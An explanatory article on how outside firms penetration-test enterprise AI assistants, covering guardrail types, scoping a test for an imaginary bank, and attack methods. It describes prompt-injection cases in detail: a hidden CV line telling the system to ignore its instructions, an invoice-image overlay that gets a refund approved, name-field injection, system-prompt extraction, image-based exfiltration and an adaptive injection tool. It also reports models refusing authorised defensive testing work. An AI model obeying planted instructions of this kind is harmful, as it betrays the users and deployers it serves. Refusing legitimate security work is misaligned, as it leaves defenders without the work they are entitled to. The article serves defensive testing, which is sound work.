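# Commissioned penetration tests of enterprise AI assistants: how outside testers audit guardrails and what the results prove

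## Enterprise assistants, their guardrails and the commissioned penetration test

An enterprise assistant is a chatbot or agent that an organisation runs for its staff or customers. It is built on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The organisation gives the model instructions, its own data and often tools, such as ways to send email or change a customer's record. An assistant with that much access can leak information or take actions its owner would never allow, so the owner adds guardrails, meaning any measures intended to keep it from saying or doing what the owner forbids. Some owners then commission a penetration test, in which they pay an outside security firm to attack the assistant for a fixed number of days and report which guardrails failed.

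How much a penetration test can prove depends heavily on which part of the assistant the testers attacked, because the parts fail in different ways.

### One question through an assistant

A recruiter might ask a company's assistant to check whether an applicant's CV meets the requirements for a job and, if it does, to draft an interview invitation. Microsoft publishes a fairly detailed account of how Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, handles such a request. Other assistants that work with company documents tend to handle requests in a similar way.

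According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the company's data for material relevant to the recruiter's question, here the CV and the job description, and adds what it finds to the question before sending it to the model. Microsoft calls this step grounding; elsewhere it is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The search runs with the recruiter's own permissions, so a salary file that the recruiter cannot open should never reach the model.

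The model's input also includes the developer's standing instructions, which form the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The input is one long text written by the developer, the recruiter and, in the CV, an applicant whom nobody at the company has met.

From this the model generates a reply, which may be plain prose or may contain a request to use a tool, such as opening the calendar to find a free hour. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. An assistant that repeats this loop to pursue a goal, with little supervision, is usually called an agent. According to Microsoft, the system then runs further searches, performs safety and compliance checks, and generates commands before anything reaches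 the screen. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* states that Copilot Chat, a version that cannot search company files on its own, logs both the question and the answer before the user sees the answer. The log doesn't block anything, but an investigator can use it to reconstruct what happened.

### Learned guardrails and fixed controls

An owner can put a guardrail at almost any point on this route.

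| Point on the route | Example of a guardrail | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | A classifier, trained on known attacks, flags suspicious input | Learned |
| System prompt | An instruction to take no orders from documents | Learned |
| Retrieval | The search returns only files the user may open | Fixed |
| Model | Training to refuse harmful requests | Learned |
| Tool calls | No email leaves until the user approves it | Fixed, but a person decides |
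| Output | The application loads no images from unknown servers | Fixed |

The split between learned guardrails and fixed controls follows the one Microsoft (2025) draws between its own probabilistic and deterministic defences. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, while deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. A learned guardrail is probabilistic because it relies on a model's judgement and can treat two similar inputs differently. A fixed control is ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. The approval step in the table is a hybrid, since the code always requires a response but a hurried person may click yes without reading.

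One known leak shows the difference between a learned guardrail and a fixed control. An attacker gets the model to include an image in its reply, with an address that points to the attacker's server and contains the user's private data. The browser sends the data when it tries to load the image, without a click from anyone. Spotlighting, a learned guardrail from Microsoft, makes this attack harder by marking outside text, for example with a special character between the words, and telling the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Microsoft added a fixed control after Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported a leak of this type. The company blocked the image route itself, so the data no longer gets out that way even if the trick still works on the model.

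Microsoft attributes the unreliability of learned guardrails to randomness. A model usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same input could refuse a request and then grant a paraphrase of it. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a learned guardrail works. *AI security testing*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends running the attacks several times, trying variations, and reporting how often they work instead of a single pass or fail.

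Fixed controls also have limits, because each one guarantees protection only against the attack it was built for. With the image route closed, an attacker can still try a clickable link or a tool that writes to a public website. Microsoft also describes leaking a single bit of information through whether the model calls a tool. The guarantee also assumes that the code was written and configured correctly. *AI Security*, by the testing firm Security Research Labs (SRLabs), describes an unsolicited review of an internet-facing enterprise assistant whose operators had left a debugging mode on. That led to administrative credentials, and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, without any need to attack the model. SRLabs notes that this is one case and doesn't show how common the problem is, but it helps explain why the firm examines configuration and identity first and the model last.

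A learned guardrail can also hide a broken fixed control. If the search gives the model a document the user has no right to see, and the model declines to discuss it, a tester who watches only the chat window will not notice the problem. OWASP still counts this as a failure because the document has already got past the access control. It advises testers to query the search index directly, without the model, using different users' credentials.

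### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own rules. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* gives the example of someone coaxing a customer-service tool into producing offensive content.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant, for instance to override the system prompt. It is indirect when the text sits in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. The recruiter's applicant could try the indirect kind. David C describes this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where the candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the line is in white text on a white page,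 the recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also reads the hidden line and may recommend the candidate because of it.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, a comparison security people readily make. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent control, because they receive instructions and data as one stream and only ever predict the next fragment of text. David C argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they prevent SQL injection, and wants them to rely more on safeguards outside the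 model that restrict what the system can do.

Indirect injection also changes whose access the attacker gets. A user who attacks an assistant through their own account should reach only what that account can reach, but someone who plants text in a document gets the access of whoever asks the assistant to read it. Microsoft describes this as containment in its account of Copilot's security, because the attacker cannot get beyond what the victim may see. That limit is real, but it still leaves a lot exposed if the victim is a finance director or a system administrator.

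Writers disagree on what "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean. NIST treats a jailbreak as an attack by the user on the restrictions placed on a model's output. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while the programmer Simon Willison holds that the two are different and complained in a March 2024 post about people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Anyone comparing reports from two testing firms has to check which usage each follows. Neither term implies damage. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data leaving or an action the user did not intend. Recorded incidents are still fairly rare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), yet in August 2026 practitioners put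 prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications for the third time running.

### What a commissioned penetration test is

Penetration testing is much older than language models. One definition in NIST's glossary describes it as a methodology in which assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", try to get round or defeat a system's security features. The British NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as a method of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach some or all of it with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. In a commissioned test, the system's owner or vendor pays an outside firm, authorises the attack, and agrees with the firm what it may attack and for how long.

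Professionals differ on the purpose of a penetration test. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), by the testing firm 7ASecurity, describes a penetration test of an AI system as a search for every possible vulnerability. The NCSC's guidance, as reported in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, instead compares the test to a financial audit. The owner should already be finding weaknesses through its own routine work, and outsiders check whether that work is good enough. For learned guardrails, the NCSC's view seems safer, because nobody can list every phrasing of every request, and a search for every vulnerability would not finish in the agreed number of days.

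The deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the assistant, is the obvious one to order a test. *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, from the UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), sets the aim of testing each of the ministry's services at least every 12 months, with external tests bought through CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for approved testing firms. Vendors also order tests. Microsoft engaged Casaba Security to test nine Copilot implementations for OWASP's ten top risks and for conventional flaws in the infrastructure behind them, and it offers a third-party assessment of Copilot for download. A customer may ask a vendor for such a report before signing a contract, or order its own test if the vendor allows it.

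Companies commission these tests partly for technical reasons and partly because of outside pressure. In *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems*, the German testing firm usd AG says that companies often build these assistants in a hurry, understand their failures poorly and connect them closely to sensitive data and tools, while regulatory requirements are increasing. usd AG sells such tests, but SRLabs' debugging case fits its description. Both firms attack the assistant as deployed, with its real permissions and connections, and usd AG repeats its attacks to measure how often they succeed.

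Several other exercises produce reports that look similar to a penetration test's. A benchmark runs a fixed list of questions or attacks and scores models for comparison, but it does not cover any one company's documents, permissions and tools. NIST defines red teaming as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods, and an open-ended version has no agreed stopping point. 7ASecurity uses the term more narrowly, for a simulated attack that tests whether the defenders notice and respond. A bug bounty, such as the one Microsoft runs for its AI products, is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a weakness, so the owner cannot know in advance who will look or how hard. An audit against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, checks an organisation's policies and processes against a list of requirements. It can end in a certificate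 without anyone having attacked the assistant, though SRLabs turns down certification work that is not backed by technical testing.

### Three claims a report may support

People use penetration test reports to support three claims: that a particular weakness exists, that the owner has fixed it, and that the assistant resists attack. Microsoft comes close to making all three in two sentences of its public account of the Casaba test. It reports that the testers had findings and that it "promptly addressed and resolved" them, and the passage appears in an article meant to reassure customers about Copilot's defences.

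The claims need quite different evidence. One working demonstration is enough to show that a weakness exists, provided someone else can reproduce it at least some of the time and the owner forbids the result.

How well the owner can verify a fix depends on the kind of guardrail that failed. If the repair is a fixed control, as with the image leak, an engineer can read the code and confirm that it blocks the route for every input. A new line in the system prompt or more training for a classifier cannot be checked this way. The original attack may have worked only on some tries, and a reworded version may still work.

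Most buyers want the report as evidence that the assistant resists attack. That claim also covers attacks the testers never tried and attackers with more time than the contract allowed. Testers cannot observe this directly, so readers have to infer it from the attacks that failed during the test.

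## Agreeing the scope, access and time

How much a failed attack shows depends on terms that the owner and the testing firm agree before testing starts. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Penetrationstests* (2026), a guide from Germany's IT security association, calls this step scoping. It notes that the client and the testers have an advantage over a real attacker because they can talk to each other.

An imaginary bank has a staff assistant that answers questions from HR documents and opens tickets with the IT support desk. The bank has hired two testers for five days, and they plan to make 600 scored attempts. Each attempt is one try at one attack goal and ends in success or failure.

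### Attackers, target and goals

Scoping usually begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they would gain. OWASP advises testers to first list every tool, data source and agent, along with every place where outside text can enter. The bank has two plausible attackers. One is an employee who wants to read files they have no right to see. The other is someone who never logs in but could put an indirect prompt injection in a leaflet from a pension or insurance supplier, because HR staff save these leaflets in the folder that the assistant searches.

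The owner then has to name the target precisely. TeleTrusT gives "our web applications" as an example of a description that is too vague, and "our online shop" as a much better one. For an assistant, even the product's name is too vague, because the model version, system prompt, filters, documents and tools behind it can change. OWASP therefore tells testers to use the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration that the owner uses in production. The bank writes these down and promises not to change them during the week.

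The scope also fixes which user roles the testers may try. Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024), a redacted report by a testing firm, shows how narrow a real scope can be. The client's application answered questions about transcripts of customer calls. Abacus received one web host to attack, one account with the role "User", and a walkthrough from the client's developers. It reported four moderate and four low risks, six of which concerned the web server and its settings. The other two were unsafe output from the model and personal data in the conversation logs. With a single account, testers can hardly compare what different kinds of user can see, and at the bank that comparison is the main purpose of the test. Abacus stated that its findings were limited to the agreed rules and that the test was "not exhaustive".

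Attack goals work best when they describe outcomes the owner would regret, such as an employee learning a colleague's salary. A goal like "test for prompt injection" names a technique but doesn't specify what would count as harm. According to TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, the firm usually tries to make the assistant speak badly of the client's own products, but some owners wouldn't mind that. OWASP suggests dropping attacks whose success the owner would accept, but keeping a record of them in case the owner's tolerance changes.

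### What the OWASP guides ask for

The *AI Testing Guide*, one of two sets of OWASP guidance relevant to scope, reached version 1.0 in November 2025. It lists 32 tests, of which 14 concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. The tests go well beyond security and include checks for biased content, invented facts and people relying too much on the system.

A five-day test can't be expected to cover all 32 tests in the OWASP guide. Several of them, such as those for poisoned training sets and for theft of the model during development, examine work done by the model's maker, and a bank that rents its model cannot give testers access to that work. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, written for the testing firm SecureLayer7, advises choosing tests by the system's design and risks, and warns that a system can pass the chosen tests and still have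 unknown weaknesses. So a statement that a firm "tested against the OWASP guide" means little unless the reader knows which tests it ran.

The other guidance comes from the OWASP AI Exchange, an online reference on AI security, and covers planning in more detail. OWASP asks the parties to agree in advance on a minimum coverage: which layers of the system the testers will attack, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. For an agent, those layers are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and any messages between agents. For an assistant that searches documents, the plan should also name the document sources and the boundaries between users' permissions. Testers should first confirm that each control works in normal use. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

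The report then has to list whatever the testers leave out. OWASP calls an untested route into the document index "a finding, not an assumption of safety". By contrast, according to TeleTrusT, a penetration test report normally lists defects and omits test cases that found none. A client who wants those test cases documented has to say so during scoping, because the extra writing costs money.

That custom does little harm when the client only wants a repair list, but a client who wants evidence of resistance can't tell from the report whether the testers tried an attack fifty times without success or never tried it. The bank therefore orders the full record, including failed attacks.

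### How much the testers may see

In a black-box test, the testers know only what an attacker would know, which for a staff assistant may mean only an ordinary user account. With more access, they can also read the system prompt, the search and tool settings, and the logs. A white-box test adds the source code. Anything in between is a grey-box test. TeleTrusT finds these labels useful for describing attackers, but when planning a test it asks instead which information would make that test efficient.

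The argument for black-box testing is realism. If a tester can use an ordinary account to get someone's salary from the assistant, an employee can too, and the bank can't attribute the result to inside help. Black-box testers also have to find out which tools the assistant has, as an attacker would, and the difficulty of doing so is part of the bank's protection. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, with all its guardrails and filters in place.

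The main argument for fuller access is that testers usually have less time than real attackers. For this reason, TeleTrusT warns in its guide against overdoing realism. With enough effort, a tester would obtain inside information or get round the firewall just as an attacker would, but this would leave less time to test the system itself. TeleTrusT therefore considers it normal to give testers credentials and broad information, and even to switch off protective mechanisms.

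Two further reasons for fuller access apply to assistants in particular. Testers with the logs can find a broken permission that the model's refusal hides in the chat window. And if a tester who has read the system prompt and knows how the ticket tool works still cannot misuse it, that is stronger evidence of security than a failed attack by someone guessing from outside. Sharing the system prompt gives up little secrecy, since attackers already try to extract it, and the OWASP catalogue includes a test for this.

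Switching off protections is harder to carry over from conventional testing to AI assistants. A firewall in front of a web shop is an obstacle between the testers and the system they are testing, but the filter in front of an assistant may be the guardrail the client is paying them to attack. The bank lifts the limit on messages per hour for the testers' accounts but leaves the input filter on, so the test will not measure how much the message limit slows a real attacker.

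LevelBlue, a security firm, distinguishes two kinds of engagement. An architecture-led test examines how the components interact and where trust boundaries lie, and a threat-led exercise simulates what a realistic adversary could achieve. A short commissioned test can draw on both by letting the testers read everything the bank is willing to show, provided that they attack only through accounts and documents an attacker could use. The report can then state which inside knowledge each successful attack relied on. This mixture seems clearly better than pure black-box testing for supporting a claim about resistance. Pure black-box testing is still the right choice for an owner who wants to know what a newcomer could do in a week.

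### Live system or copy, consent and time

Testing the live assistant leaves no doubt that the testers attacked the right system, but real staff receive the tickets they generate, and successful attacks expose real people's data. According to TeleTrusT, testers can attack a copy more aggressively because a crash disrupts nobody's work. The copy's configuration must match the live system, though, and its databases should hold anonymised or pseudonymised records. Singapore AISI says a copy of an assistant must also reproduce its memory, since earlier conversations may influence its behaviour.

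Caution on a live system also weakens the evidence. Abacus Group marks each risk as detected or exploited, and explains that testers often detect a severe risk but don't exploit it, because exploiting it might disrupt a production service and break the agreed rules. A risk that was only detected rests on the tester's inference, so the owner can dispute it more easily.

The bank cannot authorise the whole test, because it owns neither the model nor the servers. TeleTrusT asks clients to obtain written permission before the test starts, and to involve software makers and other third parties whose systems it touches, even indirectly. For the bank, those are the model provider, the cloud host and the vendor of the ticket software. A provider that doesn't know about the test will see one account sending hundreds of jailbreaks and could reasonably suspend it early in the test. The contract should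 also name who may read the results, which TeleTrusT leaves the client to decide.

The rules of engagement set out what testers may do and when they must stop. They should name a client contact who is reachable during the testers' working hours and include a plan for emergencies. For learned guardrails, the rules also need to cover when testers may stop attempting a goal. If testers may abandon a goal after a few failures, or after the first success, the number of attempts depends on the results and the success rate becomes hard to interpret. The bank's testers will therefore complete the planned number of attempts for every goal.

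Almost all commissioned tests are time-boxed, meaning they end after an agreed number of days or hours, whatever the testers have found. TeleTrusT speaks of agreeing the period, the effort or both. The period alone does not show the effort. The Abacus test, for example, ran from 17 September to 11 October 2024, which could mean one part-time tester or three full-time ones. Documentation uses the same agreed time and takes longer when the findings are more numerous or complex, so testers with five days may try fewer attacks on a weak assistant than on a strong one.

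### What Singapore's pilot learned about scoping

Contracts and scopes are mostly confidential, which makes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot unusually useful. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the participants came from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications served internal users and five served external users.

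The AI Verify Foundation's ground rules resemble those of a commissioned penetration test. The application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed it. The test had to be technical rather than a review of processes, and it had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying model.

The rules set no level of access. Resaro's *The What, Why and How of Generative AI Application Testing* describes four of the tests, on applications for recruitment, financial crime compliance, healthcare authoring and enterprise search. The firm tested the applications through the interfaces and workflows that users see. Afterwards the AI Verify Foundation recommended that future testers also check intermediate points in the application, because testing outputs alone may not be enough. It considers these checks a necessity for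 agents. This is practitioners' judgement, since nobody tested the same application both ways and compared the results, but it supports the case for fuller access.

Participants in the pilot found it hard to decide what to test. According to the AI Verify Foundation's account of test design, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers had time to cover only some of them. The risks that interested most deployers were accuracy and robustness, the rules of their own sector, and unsafe content. Deliberate attack was not among the top three, though many testers did add adversarial tests for edge cases. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how organisations choose a scope than of whether their guardrails hold. No participant had suitable test data ready, so a new set had to be built for each case.

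In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for standards under which two testers examining the same system would reach the same result, which suggests that this does not yet happen reliably. They also wanted test environments with stable interfaces. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity for organisations without deep expertise or a large security budget.

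The pilot continued as a permanent sandbox, launched on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, so the published reports are unlikely to include failure rates. Participants are asked to publish only limited details, such as the application's design, the risks considered, the methods, the thresholds for a good result and the difficulties met. The tests run in the deployer's or the tester's own environment, and no regulator certifies the application afterwards.

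The case studies that followed include FairPrice Group's public service chatbot, tested by Vulcan, and CDL's real estate agents, tested by Knovel Engineering, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world*. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that by 2026 the sandbox's studies covered fields from recruitment and healthcare to legal services. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* started with four risks and now covers five. It also advises on how much testing a given context requires and which scores are good enough.

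### The bank's scope

The bank and its testers agree the following terms.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Attackers | An employee with an ordinary account; an outsider whose text arrives in a supplier's leaflet |
| Target | The HR assistant, with model version, system prompt and filters unchanged for the week |
| Tools | Document search and ticket opening |
| Accounts | Employee, line manager and HR adviser |
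| Further access | System prompt, search and ticket settings, logs; no source code |
| Environment | A copy with the live configuration and invented staff records; its ticket system sends no email |
| Third parties | The provider allows attack text through the bank's account; its servers, and the cloud host's, are out of bounds |
| Stop rules | Stop and phone the bank if real personal data appears or a ticket reaches the real support desk; report any severe finding the same day |
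| Time | Two testers for five days, or ten tester-days |

They settle on twelve attack goals in four groups.

| Group | Attack goals | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential documents | Quote an HR case file; reveal a colleague's salary; reveal guidance meant for managers | 150 |
| Tickets | Open a ticket in a colleague's name; request system access without approval; copy confidential text into a ticket | 150 |
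| Planted text | Show the user a false payroll link; open a ticket nobody asked for; hide a policy from the answer | 150 |
| Conduct | Reveal the system prompt; write abuse about a colleague; promise a pay rise | 150 |

The testers use ten differently worded attacks for each goal and send each one five times to allow for the randomness of learned guardrails. That makes 50 attempts per goal and 600 in all.

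The testers spend two of the ten tester-days setting up and confirming that the controls work normally, and two reproducing the findings and writing the report. They spend another sending crafted requests directly to the search index and the ticket interface, bypassing the model. These requests check fixed controls, so they don't count towards the 600 attempts. The remaining five tester-days allow 120 attempts each, or one every four minutes of an eight-hour day, so scripts will have to send most of them.

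The report will list the following as untested: emails that the live ticket system sends, the source code, the provider's and host's servers, questions in languages other than English, and conversations that run over several days.

### Where a scope goes wrong

A poor test copy can exaggerate some weaknesses and hide others, so its results can't be assumed to be cautious. If the copy holds 40 documents and the live folder holds 9,000, a planted document will turn up in almost every search, and the attack will look easier than it is. If the copy gives every test account the same permissions, the testers cannot find a leak between roles. OWASP recommends adding the test document through the real indexing process, by a route an attacker would have, and also trying documents that rank low in the search.

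Excluding a tool from the test can cut an attack off just before it does harm. On the live system, the bank's ticket software emails a copy of each ticket to any address in its "notify" field. If that email function is out of scope, the testers may show that a leaflet can make the assistant open a ticket containing an HR case file, but they cannot show that the file leaves the bank. A reader of the report may then rate the finding as an internal nuisance. The email function is probably excluded because another team runs it. The essay *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* describes this pattern in older tests, where web applications and network services have separate maintainers and budgets, and different people take the blame for what testers find. The resulting scope follows the organisation chart rather than the routes an attacker could take.

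A provider may also forbid all attack text. The testers can then still send crafted requests to the ticket interface, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model, and see which ones it accepts. This gives good evidence about the fixed controls, and may be the more valuable half of the test for an assistant that can do serious damage. It does not test the refusals, the system prompt or the filters. Attacking the provider's bare model from another account would not fill this gap, because the bank's own instructions and filters would be missing.

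Finally, the client can choose a convenient scope, and has some incentive to do so. If the bank's HR department insists that its suppliers are trustworthy, the testers drop the planted-text goals and the 150 attempts that go with them. The remaining 450 attempts could all fail, and the report would be accurate but contain no evidence about an attacker who never logs in. The list of untested items is the main protection here, and it works better if it also records who asked for each exclusion and why.

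## Carrying out the attacks

The bank's two testers spend Monday setting up and learning what the assistant can access. They attack it from Tuesday to Thursday, then use Friday to reproduce their findings and write the report. Real tests are less orderly, since something a tester notices on Wednesday can send both of them back to Monday's notes.

### Mapping what the assistant can read and do

The testers begin by listing every source of text that can reach the model: the chat box, the policies and leaflets in the HR folder, existing tickets, and fields such as a user's display name. They also list what the assistant can do, which at the bank means searching documents, opening tickets and showing links. If an outsider or an ordinary employee can write text that the model reads before it takes one of these actions, the testers have a possible route for an attack. They then do ordinary work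 from each of the three accounts so they can recognise an abnormal answer later.

Some attacks succeed through unexpected input fields. *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes tests that the security firm SecuRing ran for its clients, including a bank whose application let users create assistants by entering a name, a description and instructions. When Nastaj put a demand to insult the bank in the instructions, the assistant refused it, along with various other prompts. It complied when Nastaj put the same demand in the name. Nastaj later got the assistant to reveal its system prompt, which showed that the application inserted the name there but sent the instructions as part of the user's message. A tester who had read the system prompt at the start would probably have tried the name field first, which is a practical reason to give testers more access than ordinary users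 have.

Testers should also map the ordinary web application around the model. While testing a logistics company's chatbot, Nastaj found that certain special characters in a message triggered an error message containing internal settings and staff contact addresses. Nastaj then found other client identifiers in the JavaScript that the site sends to browsers, and put one of them into the same faulty request. This time the error message contained a secret key to a Copilot service. The model played no part in this leak, so better refusal training would not have prevented it.

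Mapping can also reveal a risk before anyone attacks. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), a collection of client cases from the advisory firm Kroll, describes a telephone support line on which an AI agent asks callers about their past transactions and lets them reset their password if they answer correctly. The agent can therefore access a customer's transactions before it has verified the caller, and a successful prompt injection could disclose them and give an attacker control of the account. Kroll presents this as a possibility and does not report that its testers did it. The client accepted the design because its human call handlers had used the same process for years.

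### Probing by hand

On Tuesday morning the testers type their attacks themselves. They start with requests that the assistant should clearly refuse, such as one for a colleague's salary, and then change one thing at a time. A tester might claim to be an auditor, ask for the figures as a table, or spread the request over several messages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of attacks on AI agents that browse the web, sorts its attacks into 24 types. Many imitate authority, for example by claiming to speak for the system or by faking a policy update or verification request.

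The bank's testers can read the logs, which makes this stage much quicker. The employee sees the same refusal whether the input filter blocked the message, the search returned nothing, or the model declined to answer. The tester needs to know which of these happened to choose the next step. If the filter blocked the message, rewording it may help, but if the search excluded a file because the employee lacks permission to see it, no wording will produce the file and the tester should move on.

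Kroll tested a filter in front of an online pharmacy's assistant, which answers questions about medicines from a database of drug fact sheets. Its testers got past the filter and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information, which proves that the filter can fail. Kroll does not disclose the method or the number of failed tries, so readers cannot tell how much work an attacker would need.

Testers learn little by asking an assistant whether it would follow a malicious instruction. Chen and colleagues found that some models detected a prompt injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. The bank's testers therefore put each attack inside a normal piece of work. They use exploratory messages to choose the ten wordings for each goal, and begin the 600 scored attempts only once the wordings are fixed. If they counted the exploratory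 messages, the success rate would partly depend on how many unsuccessful approaches they happened to try.

### Automated attack tools

From Tuesday afternoon, scripts send most of the attempts. The simplest tools replay a ready-made list of attacks and save the replies for a person to read. The security firm Quarkslab did this with a tool called Spikee in a red-team exercise for a client, and its testers used the replies to decide what to investigate further. They could send a large number of messages because the application failed to limit them, which was itself a weakness. At one of Nastaj's clients, a hundred requests to pick words out of a large file made the application unavailable for about ten minutes, so it is safer to run such scripts against a copy.

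A ready-made list of attacks is not tailored to the target. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, assessed ten tools for automated penetration testing, including the AI attack tools PyRIT and Promptfoo. They report that most attack tools accept only a short statement of the objective. The resulting attacks suit a generic assistant and miss the tools, documents and business rules of the assistant under test. At the bank, such a list might contain a hundred attempts to get instructions for making a weapon and none to get a colleague's grievance file. Noumi and colleagues advise testers to write a profile of the attacker for each target and to feed back to the tool whatever the target has refused or partly granted. None of the tools they evaluated did this without extra work.

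Chen and colleagues, most of them at Perplexity, an AI search company, built a tool that adapts its attacks. It places an injection from their collection on a web page and runs a browsing agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented private data. A fixed check then determines whether the attack reached its goal. If it did not, one model analyzes the record of the run to find the cause, and another rewrites the injection. The rewriting model may change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The loop continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on tries. Injections that succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached up to 95.41% after adaptation and averaged 78.79% across the agents attacked. Because the agents ran in a sandbox, these figures are not failure rates for any company's assistant,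 but they show that a low success rate under replay is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker who rewrites injections.

Tools like this should also attack the assistant through the same path a user takes. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* applies this principle to browser assistants.

 

That 2025 paper presents a tool that generates injections and tries them inside a live browser, whereas earlier work simulated the inputs offline. The bank's testers likewise send their scripted messages through the assistant's real chat interface, so that every message passes through the input filter.

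Many testers now use language models to write attacks. Kroll, for example, uses its own models to attack its clients' models. A commercial model may refuse this work. Scale Labs, which studied 2,390 interactions from a student cyber-defence competition, points out that attackers and defenders use the same tools and technical terms, so a model can rarely tell from a single prompt which side the user is on. Models can also refuse to read attacks. When Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to judge whether web pages contained an injection, it refused between 25.12% and 30.11% of the pages, depending on the page format. WWT, which sells security services, recommends in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which lower the refusal threshold for authorised defensive work.

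Refusals also make the evidence less reliable. If the attacking model declines to write a certain type of attack, the assistant never faces it, and the log may show no successes of that type. Noumi and colleagues describe a related fault, in which part of an automated test ends normally without producing its output. Unless ordinary code checks for the missing file, the test skips a whole class of weakness and the gap looks like a clean result. They also note that cheap and expensive models refuse different things, so a firm that switches models to save money may change which attacks it runs. The bank's testers count only messages that reached the assistant, and they write by hand any attacks their model refuses.

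Noumi and colleagues argue that code must enforce an automated attacker's scope, because content the attacker reads could make the model ignore a rule in its prompt. At the bank, this means the attack script can contact only the test copy.

### Planting instructions in documents

On Wednesday the testers simulate an attack by an outsider who never logs in. They write a plausible pension leaflet with an instruction hidden in it, add it to the HR folder by the usual route, log in as an ordinary employee and ask an everyday question about pensions. The attack works only if the search finds the leaflet, the hidden text survives conversion into the model's input, and the model acts on it. The testers check each step in the logs. If the conversion dropped the hidden text, the attempt does not show that the model resists injection. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they converted web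 pages into other formats, and had to check that each injection was still there. They also reset the sandbox before every attempt. The bank's testers likewise remove each leaflet after use so that it cannot affect later attempts.

Attackers already plant prompt injections on live websites. Chen and colleagues built 32,187 of their test cases from injections that a deployed browsing agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They do not report how many of these injections caused harm.

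In paid tests, testers have also planted text in less obvious places than a leaflet. A retailer that hired Kroll used an AI agent to check photographs of receipts and pay refunds, with doubtful cases going to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, and the agent approved the refund at once. The attack didn't depend on an employee's mistake, and the attacker needed only to be an ordinary customer. Nastaj tested a chatbot that searches the internet and lists its sources, and put a script into the title and description of a public profile page. When the chatbot cited that page, the application treated the title as code, and the script could steal the user's login token. This attack didn't require persuading the model of anything, as long as the chatbot cited the page.

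### Chaining a model failure with a software flaw

Getting a model to repeat strange text is often harmless, but it becomes serious when the software around the model handles that text unsafely. Testers spend much of their remaining time looking for such cases.

In Quarkslab's exercise, the testers had a low-privilege account on a client's live system. The replies that Spikee collected showed that the assistant would include an image in its answer on request, which opened the same leak that Microsoft had to block in Copilot. The testers then found that the application also ran code contained in the model's answers, because it did not clean the answers or restrict which scripts the page could run. At this point the code ran only in their own browser. But a script could read the session token, which the server uses to recognize a logged-in user. Each conversation also had a predictable web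 address, and the server did not check whether the person opening a conversation owned it.

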